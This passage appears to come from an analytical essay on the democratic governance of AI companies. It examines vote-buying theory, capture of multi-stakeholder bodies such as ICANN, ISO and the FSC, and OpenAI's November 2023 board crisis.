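The Townhall columnist argues that few people become chief executives because many lack the vision to see where the future is heading. Amodei makes no such claim for himself, and told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making these decisions. But his comments to Patel about Anthropic suggest a subtler argument for leaving founders in charge. He spends at least a third of his time on the culture of the 2,500-person company and addresses all its staff every two weeks. He thinks they work well together because each trusts that the others are sincere about the mission. A wider electorate might weaken that commitment, because voters who had never signed up to the mission could reasonably prefer cheaper products to an expensive safety test.

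The events at OpenAI in 2023 are awkward for this view. A board whose job was to put humanity's interests first dismissed Altman, then reversed its decision within days. Landemore and Tasioulas take no side on the dismissal, but they think the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. Pressure from investors and staff may explain just as much, but either way, the directors' commitment to the mission didn't give them the power to enforce their decision.

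Sincere people also disagree about what a mission requires. Amodei and six colleagues say they left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a different approach to making AI safe. Founders are also an unusual sample of the people who care about safety, because those who thought nobody should build the technology didn't start AI companies. This is the unilateralist's curse again, in which the most optimistic person able to act decides for everybody else.

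Outsiders can't easily check a founder's sincerity, and a successor may not share it. Zuckerberg, a founder himself, writes that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not historically led to safe outcomes. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* reports Amodei's statement that the company can dismiss him, so Anthropic doesn't depend entirely on its founders' character. How strong a check this is depends partly on how many votes the founders hold.

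### Whether to build it at all

Obsolete raises the more basic objection that nobody asked the public whether to build this technology. It argues that a legitimate democratic process would start with that question. Instead, companies consult people about how to change a product, which Obsolete calls little more than "market research". It asks Amodei whether any country's public would vote to develop a general substitute for its own labour.

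This objection also applies to some of the democratic proposals. Frazier's council, for example, would choose principles for models that the government was going to buy anyway. Landemore's assembly on the pace of development comes closer to answering the objection.

Amodei argues against a ban because other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway, and because the world would lose the technology's medical benefits. The first point is a serious objection to any national vote to stop development, but a weaker one to a vote on safety conditions, which Amodei supports in some form.

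The writer is confident that the public would vote no, but current polls don't establish that. In the polls Austin cites, 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation, 63% favour pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These figures measure support for rules and for a conditional pause. They count against the Townhall columnist's suggestion that the market already expresses what people want, since someone who buys a car can still want speed limits. But people who want safety standards may differ over whether Congress, an agency of the kind Himmelreich has in mind or a citizens' assembly should set them. Rose finds that Americans agree on very little about whom to trust, which suggests that none of these bodies would have the support of the full 86%.

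## Does adding members raise the price of buying a decision?

An outsider would seem to need more money to buy a decision from a large body than from a small one. Suppose a governing body decides by majority vote, and a measure would cost each member the equivalent of $10,000. On a board of five, the outsider needs three votes and must pay a little over $10,000 for each, or about $30,000 in total. On a council of 101, she needs 51 votes, which cost about $510,000. An outsider who stood to gain $400,000 from the measure would profit from bribing the board but not the council.

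This sum assumes that the outsider pays each seller for the full loss and that nobody bids against her. Two well-known models each drop one of these assumptions, and in both the price can stop growing with the number of members.

### Paying only for decisive votes

*Bribing Voters* (Ernesto Dal Bó, 2004 working paper; journal version 2007) describes a cleverer offer. The briber promises each board member $1 for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be pivotal, meaning that the measure would have failed without it. The table shows a member's payoffs under this offer.

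| Other members voting yes | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the measure fails either way) | $0 | +$1 |
| 2 (her vote decides) | $0 | +$1, after a loss of $10,000 and a bribe of $10,001 |
| 3 or 4 (the measure passes either way) | −$10,000 | −$9,999 |

Voting yes leaves each member $1 better off in every row, so all five vote yes whatever they expect the others to do, and the measure passes 5–0. It would also have passed 4–1, so nobody's vote was pivotal and the briber owes only $5. On a council of 101, the briber would owe $101 and could impose losses of more than $1 million on the members.

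The board is therefore cheaper to bribe than a single official, who would hold out for $10,000 because her decision always determines the outcome. In Dal Bó's explanation, the measure can pass without any one committee member's consent, so refusing the bribe doesn't protect her from it.

Talking beforehand doesn't help the members, because each of them still gains by promising to vote no and then voting yes. A binding contract that makes anyone who votes yes compensate the others would help, and Dal Bó thinks a disciplined political party can enforce something similar. But if a party leader can deliver her members' votes, the briber can approach her alone.

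The voting record wouldn't reveal the scheme either. The briber can make the offer to any number of members above a bare majority, so on a council of 101 the scheme could produce any result from 52–49 to 101–0.

Dal Bó offers his model as one explanation of why some interest groups obtain favours worth far more than they spend on politicians. He cites American data in which the benefits averaged around 10,000 times the spending. These data only weakly support the model, since a politician may have agreed with the group already. Dal Bó concedes that a briber may find it hard to communicate the model's intricate offers quickly and safely.

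Simpler offers can also cost less than the sum. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives an example with three members, each of whom would lose at most $1 but doesn't know the others' losses. A briber who approaches only two of them must pay $1 each to be certain of winning, because each knows that her vote is needed. If the briber offers the same bribe to all three, each thinks her vote is less likely to matter, so about 30 cents each is enough. Bribing the third member reduces the total from $2 to about 90 cents.

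### Unanimity, secrecy and doubt

Under a unanimity rule every yes vote is pivotal, so the briber owes each member the full $10,000. The table uses Dal Bó's formulas to compare this rule with other arrangements.

| How the body votes | Price with 5 members | Price with 101 members |
|---|---|---|
| By majority, in public | $5 | $101 |
| By majority, in public, and a yes vote also costs the member $2,000 in reputation | about $10,000 | about $202,000 |
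| By majority, in secret | about $30,000 | about $510,000 |
| Unanimously | about $50,000 | about $1,010,000 |

Unanimity protects only against an outsider who wants a proposal to pass, because an outsider who wants to block a new safety rule needs to buy only one member's veto. Dal Bó also thinks giving every member a veto would make most real committees ineffective.

He suggests letting members hear the offers and then vote secretly on whether to switch to a unanimity rule. If any one member of the board of five can force the switch, buying the measure costs the full $50,000. If the switch takes three votes, the briber can buy the measure for $30,000 by paying three members to block the switch. If it takes all five, she needs to pay only one member, for $10,000. A supermajority is enough if some members would never take a bribe. For example, if 20 of the 101 council members are incorruptible,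 a rule that requires 81 votes makes each of the other 81 pivotal.

Under a secret ballot, the briber can't see whose vote was pivotal, so she can only promise to pay if the measure passes. To be sure of winning, she must promise a majority of members their full loss. The simple sum then applies again, and extra members do raise the price. The protection is weaker if the body publishes the vote count. In theory, a briber could use the count to design offers that cost almost nothing, but Dal Bó found such schemes fragile, and they work only if members know about one another's offers.

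Public voting has the advantage that constituents can punish a member who votes the wrong way. In the second row of the table, this punishment costs her $2,000 even if the measure would have passed without her, so the briber has to cover that cost for everyone who votes yes. On a board of five, public voting is as expensive for the briber as secret voting once the personal cost reaches $15,000. Public voting also lets constituents remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones.

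Dal Bó concludes that ballots should be secret unless the pressure on individual members is strong and comes from well-informed people. By that rule, a citizens' assembly should vote in secret, because its members represent only themselves and don't stand for re-election. Elected delegates from trade unions or consumer groups might do better to vote in public, provided the members of those groups follow the council's work closely.

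The scheme also depends on the members trusting the briber. If exactly three board members vote yes, all three votes are pivotal and she owes about $30,000. If exactly 51 council members do, she owes about $510,000. She expects to pay almost nothing, but she has to convince the members that she could and would pay the full sum. A larger council therefore doesn't cost her more money, but its members have to trust her for a larger amount.

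Suppose the members think there is a 10% chance that the briber won't pay. The promised $10,001 is then worth about $9,000 to a member whose vote is pivotal, and that member will refuse. The briber could promise $11,200 to make up for this, but members may find a larger promise harder to believe, and no court will enforce it. Dal Bó points out that a corporation that deals with one legislature after another has a reason to build a reputation for keeping its word. An AI developer would have the same reason if it faced the same council for many years.

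### A rival buyer

Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, study vote buying when a second buyer can outbid the first. Suppose a company wants a board of nine to approve the release of a model, and a rival has $12,000 to spend on stopping it. The members don't care whether the model is released and will sell their votes to the higher bidder. The company makes its offers first, and then the rival makes its own.

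If the company buys only five votes, the rival can win by buying back one of them. The company must pay each of the five at least $12,000, or $60,000 in all. If it buys seven, the rival needs three back, so $4,000 each is enough and the total falls to $28,000. If it buys all nine, the rival needs five back, so the company can pay $2,400 each, or $21,600 in all.

Buying more votes than necessary is cheaper for the company because its rival then has to buy back more votes to win. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) explains that the company should also make every vote it buys equally expensive to buy back, since the rival will go after the cheapest ones.

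The same reasoning works for a body of any size. If the number of members, *n*, is odd and a rival has *W* to spend, a company that buys every vote forces the rival to win back (*n*+1)/2 of them. The company pays each member *W* divided by that number, so the total is 2*n*/(*n*+1) × *W*, which is always less than twice *W*. In the example, the price is $20,000 for a board of five, $21,600 for nine and about $23,765 for 101, and it stays below $24,000 however many members join.

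*Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) expresses the price as a multiple of what the rival would spend. When the members are indifferent, this multiple depends only on the voting rule. It stays below two under majority rule, but a two-thirds rule raises the ceiling to three because the rival has to win back only about a third of the members. Requiring a separate board of nine to approve the release as well raises the price even more, doubling it from $21,600 to $43,200, because the company has to protect each board against the rival's full $12,000. Adding 92 members to the first board instead would raise the price by only about $2,165.

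This changes if the members have views of their own. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a member may dislike voting for the release, whatever the result. Suppose each member would need $10,000 to overcome that dislike, and the rival still has $12,000. The company's cheapest plan is to buy six votes on the board of nine, for $96,000, or 58 on the council of 101, for $667,000. Dal Bó's model gives a similar result when a yes vote damages a member's reputation. In both models, extra members make a public majority vote much more expensive to buy only if each member has a personal reason not to sell their vote.

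A rival bidder matters just as much, since indifferent members will sell their votes for very little without one. For the reasons Olson gave, the public is unlikely to raise $12,000 to stop a release that would harm each person only slightly. The competition that Groseclose and Snyder describe is more likely when the other side is also a company or a government.

Critics of the model object to its fixed order of moves, because nothing stops the rival from approaching members at the same time as the company. Groseclose and Snyder argue that defenders of the status quo often do get the last chance to respond. Le Breton and colleagues describe a version in which both sides can keep raising their offers until one runs out of money. If the members are indifferent, the side with the larger budget wins, and the number of members again makes no difference.

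Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that the original paper's condition for when a buyer would choose a bare majority was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted this and corrected the condition by adding an assumption. The nine-member example doesn't rely on that condition.

Fehrler and Schneider tested the model on 162 students in Zurich, who played the two buyers. Most of them bid for the votes of seven members played by a computer. When the company's side moved first, students in that role generally bought more votes than they needed, though they bought fewer extra votes when the members disliked the measure. In four of the five scenarios with identical members, the most common number of bribes matched the theory's prediction, but the average was far from it in all five. The theory did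 worse when both sides made their offers at the same time. The experiment supports the buyers' part of the model, but it can't show how people would respond to a bribe, because the computer sold every vote to the higher bidder.

### Aid to Security Council members

Bribes are hard to observe, but governments publish figures on foreign aid. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used these figures to look for payments to members of the United Nations Security Council. The Council has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes. Five members are permanent and have vetoes, while the other ten serve two-year terms and can't stand again immediately.

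Between 1946 and 2001, a developing country received 59% more American aid on average while it sat on the UN Security Council. Members received no extra aid in the years when the Council was least in the news, and about 170% more, or roughly $45 million for a typical country, in the years when it was most in the news. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and returned to about its old level soon after the country left. If a seat only made a country's needs more visible, the aid should have lasted longer. *Trading Favors?* (2020) cites later research that found temporary members also received more World Bank projects.

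These payments are hard to reconcile with Dal Bó's near-zero price. On one standard measure, each rotating member has less than 0.2% of the power on the Council, and most resolutions pass unanimously. A rotating member's vote is therefore rarely pivotal, yet the United States seems to have paid for it. One possible reason is that governments suffer at home or abroad for voting with Washington, which would be the kind of personal loss that raises the price in both models. Another is that the United States wants broad support for its resolutions and will pay for more votes than it needs to pass them.

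Kuziemko and Werker couldn't test whether the aid changed any votes, because nobody knows how the countries would have voted without it. They also didn't compare the aid per member before and after the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in the mid-1960s, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of size. They do show that 15 members were few enough for a rich government to reward individually when the stakes were high.

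### Olympic and World Cup votes

The International Olympic Committee is several times larger than the Security Council. In June 1995 its members chose Salt Lake City to host the 2002 Winter Games, with 54 of 89 votes in the first round. The city's bid committee had given members and their relatives more than $1 million in cash, travel, college tuition and other benefits, which became public in late 1998. The Olympic committee expelled six members, and four others resigned. A judge later acquitted the bid's two leaders of criminal charges.

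The scandal shows that a secret ballot among about 90 people doesn't stop a bidder from trying to buy goodwill, but not that the gifts decided the vote. Even if all ten members who left had voted for Salt Lake City, the city would still have had a majority of the other votes, 44 of 79. The case also only partly supports Madison's idea that large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. This one came out, but more than three years after the vote, and Salt Lake City kept the Games.

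FIFA, the world governing body of football, is the closest thing to a test of whether the number of voters matters, because it changed who votes on World Cup hosts. In December 2010, 22 members of its executive committee awarded the 2018 World Cup to Russia and the 2022 one to Qatar. FIFA had already suspended two other members over allegations that they had offered to sell their votes. In 2020 American prosecutors alleged that several members had taken bribes in connection with the two awards. The Russian and Qatari organisers denied this.

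FIFA has since moved the final decision to its congress, where each of its 211 national associations has one vote. In 2018 the congress voted 134 to 65 to award the 2026 tournament to the United States, Canada and Mexico rather than Morocco. No comparable bribery scandal has followed that vote. Under the simple sum, a briber would have needed about nine times as many votes as in 2010.

But American and Swiss investigators had also begun arresting football officials in 2015, which made taking a bribe much more dangerous, and FIFA published how each association voted. By Dal Bó's reasoning, publishing votes protects against bribery if supporters at home would punish a bad choice, but otherwise makes votes cheaper to buy. One contested vote isn't enough to separate the effects of the number of voters, publicity and fear of prosecution.

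The congress had only one bid to vote on for each of the next two tournaments. In October 2023 the FIFA Council, which has 37 members and replaced the executive committee, backed a single bid for 2030, with matches on three continents. FIFA's rotation rules then left only Asia and Oceania eligible to host in 2034, and their associations had less than four weeks to declare an interest. Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. In December 2024 the congress approved both bids together, by acclamation.

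This case shows how control of the agenda can cancel the effect of adding members. Each tournament had one bidder, so someone who wanted to influence the result had little reason to approach the 211 associations and much more reason to approach the 37 people who set the timetable and decided which bids could go forward. None of this is evidence that anyone took a bribe in 2023 or 2024.

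## Do seats reserved for different groups stay independent?

FIFA's 211 voters are all football associations. Reserving seats for different kinds of group might protect a body better than adding voters of one kind, because an outsider who wins over the companies still has to win over the charities and the engineers. Suppose she has a 30% chance with each of three groups, and success with one doesn't help her with the others. Her chance of winning over all three is then under 3%. But if all three depend on the same source of money, it could be close to 30%. The protection depends on the groups being independent of one another, which reserving seats can't guarantee.

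### The users' directors at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit, has coordinated the internet's system of names and addresses since 1998, when it took over from the US government and its contractors. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, the original plan balanced industry against the public. Technical and commercial organisations would choose nine directors, individual internet users around the world would choose nine more, and the president would hold the nineteenth seat.

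Users only ever elected five directors, one in each of five world regions. The board had wanted users to elect a council that would then pick the directors, but in March 2000 it gave way to objections from campaign groups and agreed to a direct vote. Any internet user aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could register. ICANN's *Bylaws* (2000) gave sitting directors four of the seven places on the committee that nominated candidates, although users could also nominate their own.

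Some people feared that a company or a well-organised pressure group would sign up enough supporters to sweep the election. The Carter Center (2000), which observed the vote, reported that 158,000 people registered, about 76,000 of them activated their membership with a code sent by post, and 34,035 voted. Its observers saw no sign of deliberate manipulation, but weaknesses in registration made it virtually impossible to check the list of voters. Africa's seat would also have been very easy to capture, because only 130 people voted there, compared with 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific, and 66 votes were enough for a majority.

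The committee's candidates won in three regions. North America and Europe elected candidates nominated by users: Karl Auerbach, a researcher at the equipment maker Cisco, and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a self-employed journalist. HPCwire (2000) lists a Fujitsu employee among the other winners. So two of the five directors who were supposed to represent users worked for large technology companies. But an employer is a poor guide to how someone will vote, and Auerbach became the board's most persistent dissenter.

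In March 2002 the board passed a resolution that moved away from elections, by 14 votes to one with two abstentions. Auerbach cast the vote against. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2002) record the board's concern about holding elections among "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". Müller-Maguhn had proposed guaranteeing that successors to the users' directors would be elected or selected, but the board rejected this by 12 votes to five. In *Diary*, Auerbach (2002) complained that directors had received most of the resolutions only a few hours in advance. The terms of the users' five directors ended later that year, and ICANN never held another such election.

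The board had reason to worry about the voter list, but it dealt with the risk of capture by abolishing the users' seats. The users' directors couldn't stop it, since they held only five of the 19 seats and didn't vote together. All three of the nominating committee's successful candidates supported the main resolution, and two of them also voted against the guarantee.

Today one of ICANN's 16 voting directors comes from the organisations that represent users. BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims* explains that a nominating committee chooses eight, three specialist organisations choose two each, and the president holds the last seat. ICANN (2026) reports that companies that run or sell domain names supplied about 96% of the $127 million that funded its operations in the nine months to March 2026. Since 2016, ICANN's member groups have at least had formal procedures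 for removing directors or recalling the whole board.

### The sale of .org

ICANN's next big test came in November 2019, when the Internet Society agreed to sell its subsidiary, the Public Interest Registry, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The registry is a nonprofit that runs the .org domain, which millions of charities and other organisations use. The sale would turn it into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. ICANN had to consent to the sale.

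ICANN's own advisory committee for internet users raised concerns, and 824 nonprofits signed a letter of protest, but none of them could block the sale. They had little reason to expect ICANN to listen, since earlier in 2019 it had removed the limits on .org prices after receiving over 3,000 comments against the change and six in favour.

Those figures come from *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020), a letter that California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, sent to ICANN on 15 April 2020. His office supervises charities in the state and can take legal action against those that depart from their stated purposes. It had subpoenaed ICANN in January. Becerra wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and promised to take any action necessary to protect nonprofits.

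The board was due to decide two days later. Domain Name Wire's *ICANN's attorney general problem* (2020) reports that the board abruptly dropped the item, and says that Becerra, unlike the other opponents, "has teeth". Gizmodo's *Sale of .Org Registry to Private Equity Vampires Stalled* cites a report in the Register, a technology news site, that the letter had unnerved ICANN enough to delay the decision until 4 May. On 30 April the board refused its consent.

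ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) describes Becerra's letter as a factor that did not decide the matter by itself. The board also objected to the debt, the lack of detail about some investors and Ethos's inexperience at running a registry. It might have refused anyway, but the sudden postponement suggests that the letter influenced the board.

Ethos had tried to reassure critics by offering a "Stewardship Council" with a binding veto over changes to the registry's policies on censorship and user data. But the registry's board would have had to approve the council's members, so ICANN thought the owners could capture it. A company could offer critics of its AI models a similar veto, but the veto would be worth much less if the company decided who could hold it.

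Becerra's intervention also had a downside. CircleID's *Preserving ICANN's Independence Through Bold Action, Not Inaction* (2020) warns that many governments want more power to censor the internet, and that influence over ICANN would help them get it. *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020) reports Ethos's complaint that the refusal had "broad industry implications". An official who can protect an organization from its own board can also use that power to coerce it. An important limit on Becerra's power was that he had to base his case on the public purposes in ICANN's own founding documents.

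### Microsoft's document format

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, whose subscriptions partly fund it. These bodies vote on proposed standards, and many decide how to vote by consulting committees of companies, public agencies and other interested groups. ISO therefore brings together many countries and many kinds of organisation within them.

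In 2007 ISO and its sister body for electrical standards voted on Office Open XML, the format in which Microsoft Office saves documents. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an international standard, and IBM and other Microsoft competitors campaigned against adding a second one. The vote mattered because some governments wanted to buy only software that used standard formats.

Approval required at least two-thirds of the votes from countries registered as participants in the relevant joint committee to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all national votes to be against. Abstentions didn't count. To become a participant, a country needed only to ask and accept a duty to vote. In the months before the September deadline, the number of participants rose from about 30 to 41, and most of the newcomers voted yes.

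| | Participants in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | All votes against (at most 25% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

The format narrowly failed the first time. Five participants could have reversed the result by voting yes instead of no.

The seats on Sweden's committee were easy to fill. Any organisation could join for a fee of about $2,500. More than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft business partners, joined shortly before the committee met in August 2007, and it then voted 25 to six in favour, with three abstentions. Fees for 20 new members would have totalled about $50,000, a tiny sum for Microsoft. A Microsoft employee had written to partners urging them to join and vote yes, and had suggested they could expect extra marketing support in return. Microsoft said this was one employee's mistake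 and that it had withdrawn the offer.

The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once. It had no time to arrange another before the international deadline, so Sweden abstained. The rush of new members had broken no rule, so the result might well have stood if everyone had voted only once.

Norway had the opposite problem, because its committee had varied members who held to their view but could only advise. Most of them opposed the format in 2008, but the managers of the national standards body voted yes anyway, and 13 of the 23 members later resigned.

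The format passed in March 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed over how the process had been run, but their appeals failed. None of this proves that Microsoft captured ISO. Some countries may have changed their minds on the merits, since national bodies had sent in about 3,500 comments and a meeting in Geneva had revised the text before the second vote. The supermajority rule had at least forced Microsoft's side to answer its critics. But the variety of countries and committees did little to prevent Microsoft from recruiting its own voters.

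### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets standards for well-managed forests and lets companies that meet them put its label on their wood and paper. Its members belong to one of three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries have half the votes and members from poorer countries have the other half. Members elect the board, which has an equal number of directors from each chamber.

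These fixed weights block the tactic that worked in Sweden. If 500 timber companies joined, the economic chamber would still have a third of the votes. To gain more, the companies would have to get supporters into the other two chambers, where those supporters would need to pass as environmental or social groups.

A policy motion needs majority support in every chamber, so any one of them can block the other two. For example, the FSC refused for many years to certify most plantations on land cleared of natural forest after November 1994. Companies and members in several poorer countries wanted a later date, since the rule shut out plantations whose current owners might have had no part in the clearing. Many environmental members feared that a change would reward deforestation. The chambers finally agreed in 2022 to move the date to the end of 2020, on condition that companies repair or compensate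 for past harm.

The chambers protect existing rules, as Tsebelis would expect. That helped environmental groups in the dispute about plantations, but it hurt them when they wanted stricter rules or tougher enforcement. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation left in 2010, complaining that certified companies were still logging forests of high natural value. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018, arguing that the label worked unevenly and could not guarantee protection where government was weak. Other large environmental groups, including WWF, stayed.

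Departures like these can change a chamber's position without anyone paying or recruiting its members. Suppose that 45 of 100 environmental members would accept a weaker rule and 55 would not. If 20 of the opponents resign in disgust, the remaining members favour the weaker rule by 45 to 35. The chamber still has a third of the votes and still appears to represent environmental interests independently.

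Funding is another weak point. Most of the FSC's income comes from fees paid by the companies it certifies, and those companies also choose and pay the auditors who inspect them, so a lenient auditor may win more business. Even so, the FSC has acted against powerful companies, cutting ties in 2007 with Asia Pulp & Paper, one of the world's largest paper producers, over the destruction of forests in Indonesia. Customers had reason to care about this because the label is valuable only while they trust it.

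### Forty initiatives

A few famous bodies may not be typical. The nonprofit MSI Integrity spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives, and its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 of them, including the FSC. Each has a governing body drawn from several kinds of group, sets international standards that affect human rights, and has some way of checking whether members comply. The researchers examined the standards, the monitoring, the complaint and compensation procedures, and the evidence of what the initiatives had achieved.

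MSI Integrity's earlier survey, *The New Regulators* (2018), found that in 40% of the initiatives, one kind of group had at least twice as many representatives on the main governing body as any other. One in five initiatives could not punish a member that broke the rules, even by suspending it.

MSI Integrity found that, among initiatives that published who sat on their main governing body, only 13% included people affected by the companies' conduct, such as the workers or villagers the standards were supposed to protect. By comparison, 98% included both industry and civil society, and 40% included governments. Campaign groups may speak for affected people, but a campaigner in London and a plantation worker in Indonesia can want different things, for instance when a boycott would put the worker out of a job.

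MSI Integrity's 2020 report concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives did not effectively hold companies to account, protect people from abuses or help victims obtain a remedy. The group still values them as places for learning, dialogue and building trust, according to the summary quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*.

These findings fit the idea that companies dominate such bodies, but they don't establish it. A body can fail because a narrow group controls it, or because it has too little money, weak legal powers or too few inspectors. The figures on seats are also a poor measure of influence, and the 2018 survey called for more research on whether representation leads to real participation. An essay in MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs* series argues that influence inside an initiative depends on having the time and money to take part. A company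 can assign a full-time employee to a committee, while a small charity's director may have only her spare evenings for it. The essay adds that, because companies join voluntarily, even a representative with a vote doesn't really help to govern the industry.

The reply in Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* partly defends the initiatives, pointing out that the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement had exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance too. The initiatives often exist where governments fail to enforce their own laws, so a weak one may still be worth having if the alternative is no protection at all. But it may do harm if it gives a government an excuse not to act. A survey of 40 initiatives can't determine which is the case unless it also covers comparable industries that had none.

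### Conditions for independence

All of these bodies had varied members, so variety alone can't explain why some resisted pressure better than others. The individual disputes suggest conditions that might explain the difference.

| Dispute | Who could fill the seats or add voters | Who could stop the decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's user elections | Any user who registered | Nobody outside the board's majority | The board ended the elections |
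| Sale of .org | A committee and specialist groups | ICANN's board, under pressure from the attorney general | The board refused consent |
| Swedish vote on Microsoft's format | Any organisation that paid the fee | The standards institute, on procedural grounds | The newcomers' side won, but the institute annulled the vote |
| FSC's rule on plantations | New members, but each chamber's weight was fixed | Any one chamber | The rule lasted until all three agreed to change it |

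The most obvious condition for independence is that outsiders can't easily create new voters. The FSC's fixed weights give some protection against this, but Sweden's committee had none. Checking who applicants really represent would also help, as long as the company under scrutiny doesn't do the checking.

Each group also needs the power to defend its own seats. The users' directors at ICANN had full votes on ordinary business but could not stop the other directors from abolishing their seats. A rule that no group loses its seats without its consent would have protected them, though it would also make a captured group harder to remove.

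The body may need an outsider with the power to enforce its purposes. Such an outsider made a difference to the .org sale, and Olken similarly found that government audits reduced missing spending on Indonesian roads. The outsider's power should be narrow, like Becerra's duty to uphold a charity's stated purposes, or the body may become dependent on a government.

It is less clear whether industry funding weakens independence. Industry pays for most of the work of both ICANN and the FSC, yet ICANN turned down a billion-dollar deal and the FSC expelled a major company. This may be partly because the fees come from many companies, most of which had no stake in either decision. A body that depended on three or four AI developers for its funding would be in a weaker position, which could be a problem for the standards body that some of them are planning.

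A single clear failure is enough to refute the claim that reserved seats are sufficient, but four disputes are too few to show that these conditions are sufficient or how much each one contributes. Many other explanations would fit the four disputes equally well, such as the amount of press attention or the skill of particular campaigners. The sample is also biased towards open fights, since a body whose members had quietly come to depend on one company might never have a contested vote to study.

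## Can a board or trust hold out against investors, founders and staff?

ICANN could refuse the sale of .org without losing anything it needed to run the internet's address system. A board or trust that governs an AI developer has less freedom, because the people it may have to overrule are often people the company needs. Investors supply the money and computers, founders have the staff's loyalty, and the staff can leave. How well a board or trust can resist them depends on who appoints it, who can remove or dissolve it, what information it can get, and whether it has ever used its power without the decision being reversed.

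### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, because it needed far more money than donors would give. The nonprofit's board fully controlled the subsidiary. The directors chose their own successors, and their duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on its members.

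By November 2023 the board had six members. Three ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, which gave them the four votes they needed to dismiss Altman.

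- Friday 17 November: The four directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.
- Saturday 18 November: Investors pressed for Altman's return. A senior executive told staff that the board had not acted over wrongdoing, finances or safety practices, and called the dismissal a breakdown in communication.
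- Sunday 19 November: Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.
- Monday 20 November: More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
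- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, alongside Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

The board had its full legal authority throughout those five days. No shareholder could outvote the four directors, and no court had ordered them to reverse their decision. But they needed a chief executive whom people would work for. Although the chief executive formally needed only the board's support, anyone in the job also needed the support of most of the staff and of the company that supplied the computers. In the terms of selectorate theory, the real winning coalition was much larger than the formal one, and most of it wanted Altman.

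The staff had financial interests as well as loyalties. OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis seemed likely to stop the sale. Leaving seemed safe, because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company itself. As Olson would have expected, a few hundred people with large sums at stake organised over a weekend, while the general public, whose interests the board was supposed to put first, had no way to take part.

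The directors also lacked information they needed. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Part-time directors without their own staff could do little to check what he told them. They then weakened their position by explaining almost nothing to employees, who had to choose between supporting a popular chief executive and accepting a decision the board would not justify.

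It's still unclear how much of the dispute was about safety. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety, finances or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The episode is therefore good evidence that a board with full legal power can lose to staff and suppliers, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board found a dangerous fault in a model and could show it to everyone.

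### The "Ben & Jerry's risk"

The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think OpenAI's directors had too much freedom. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

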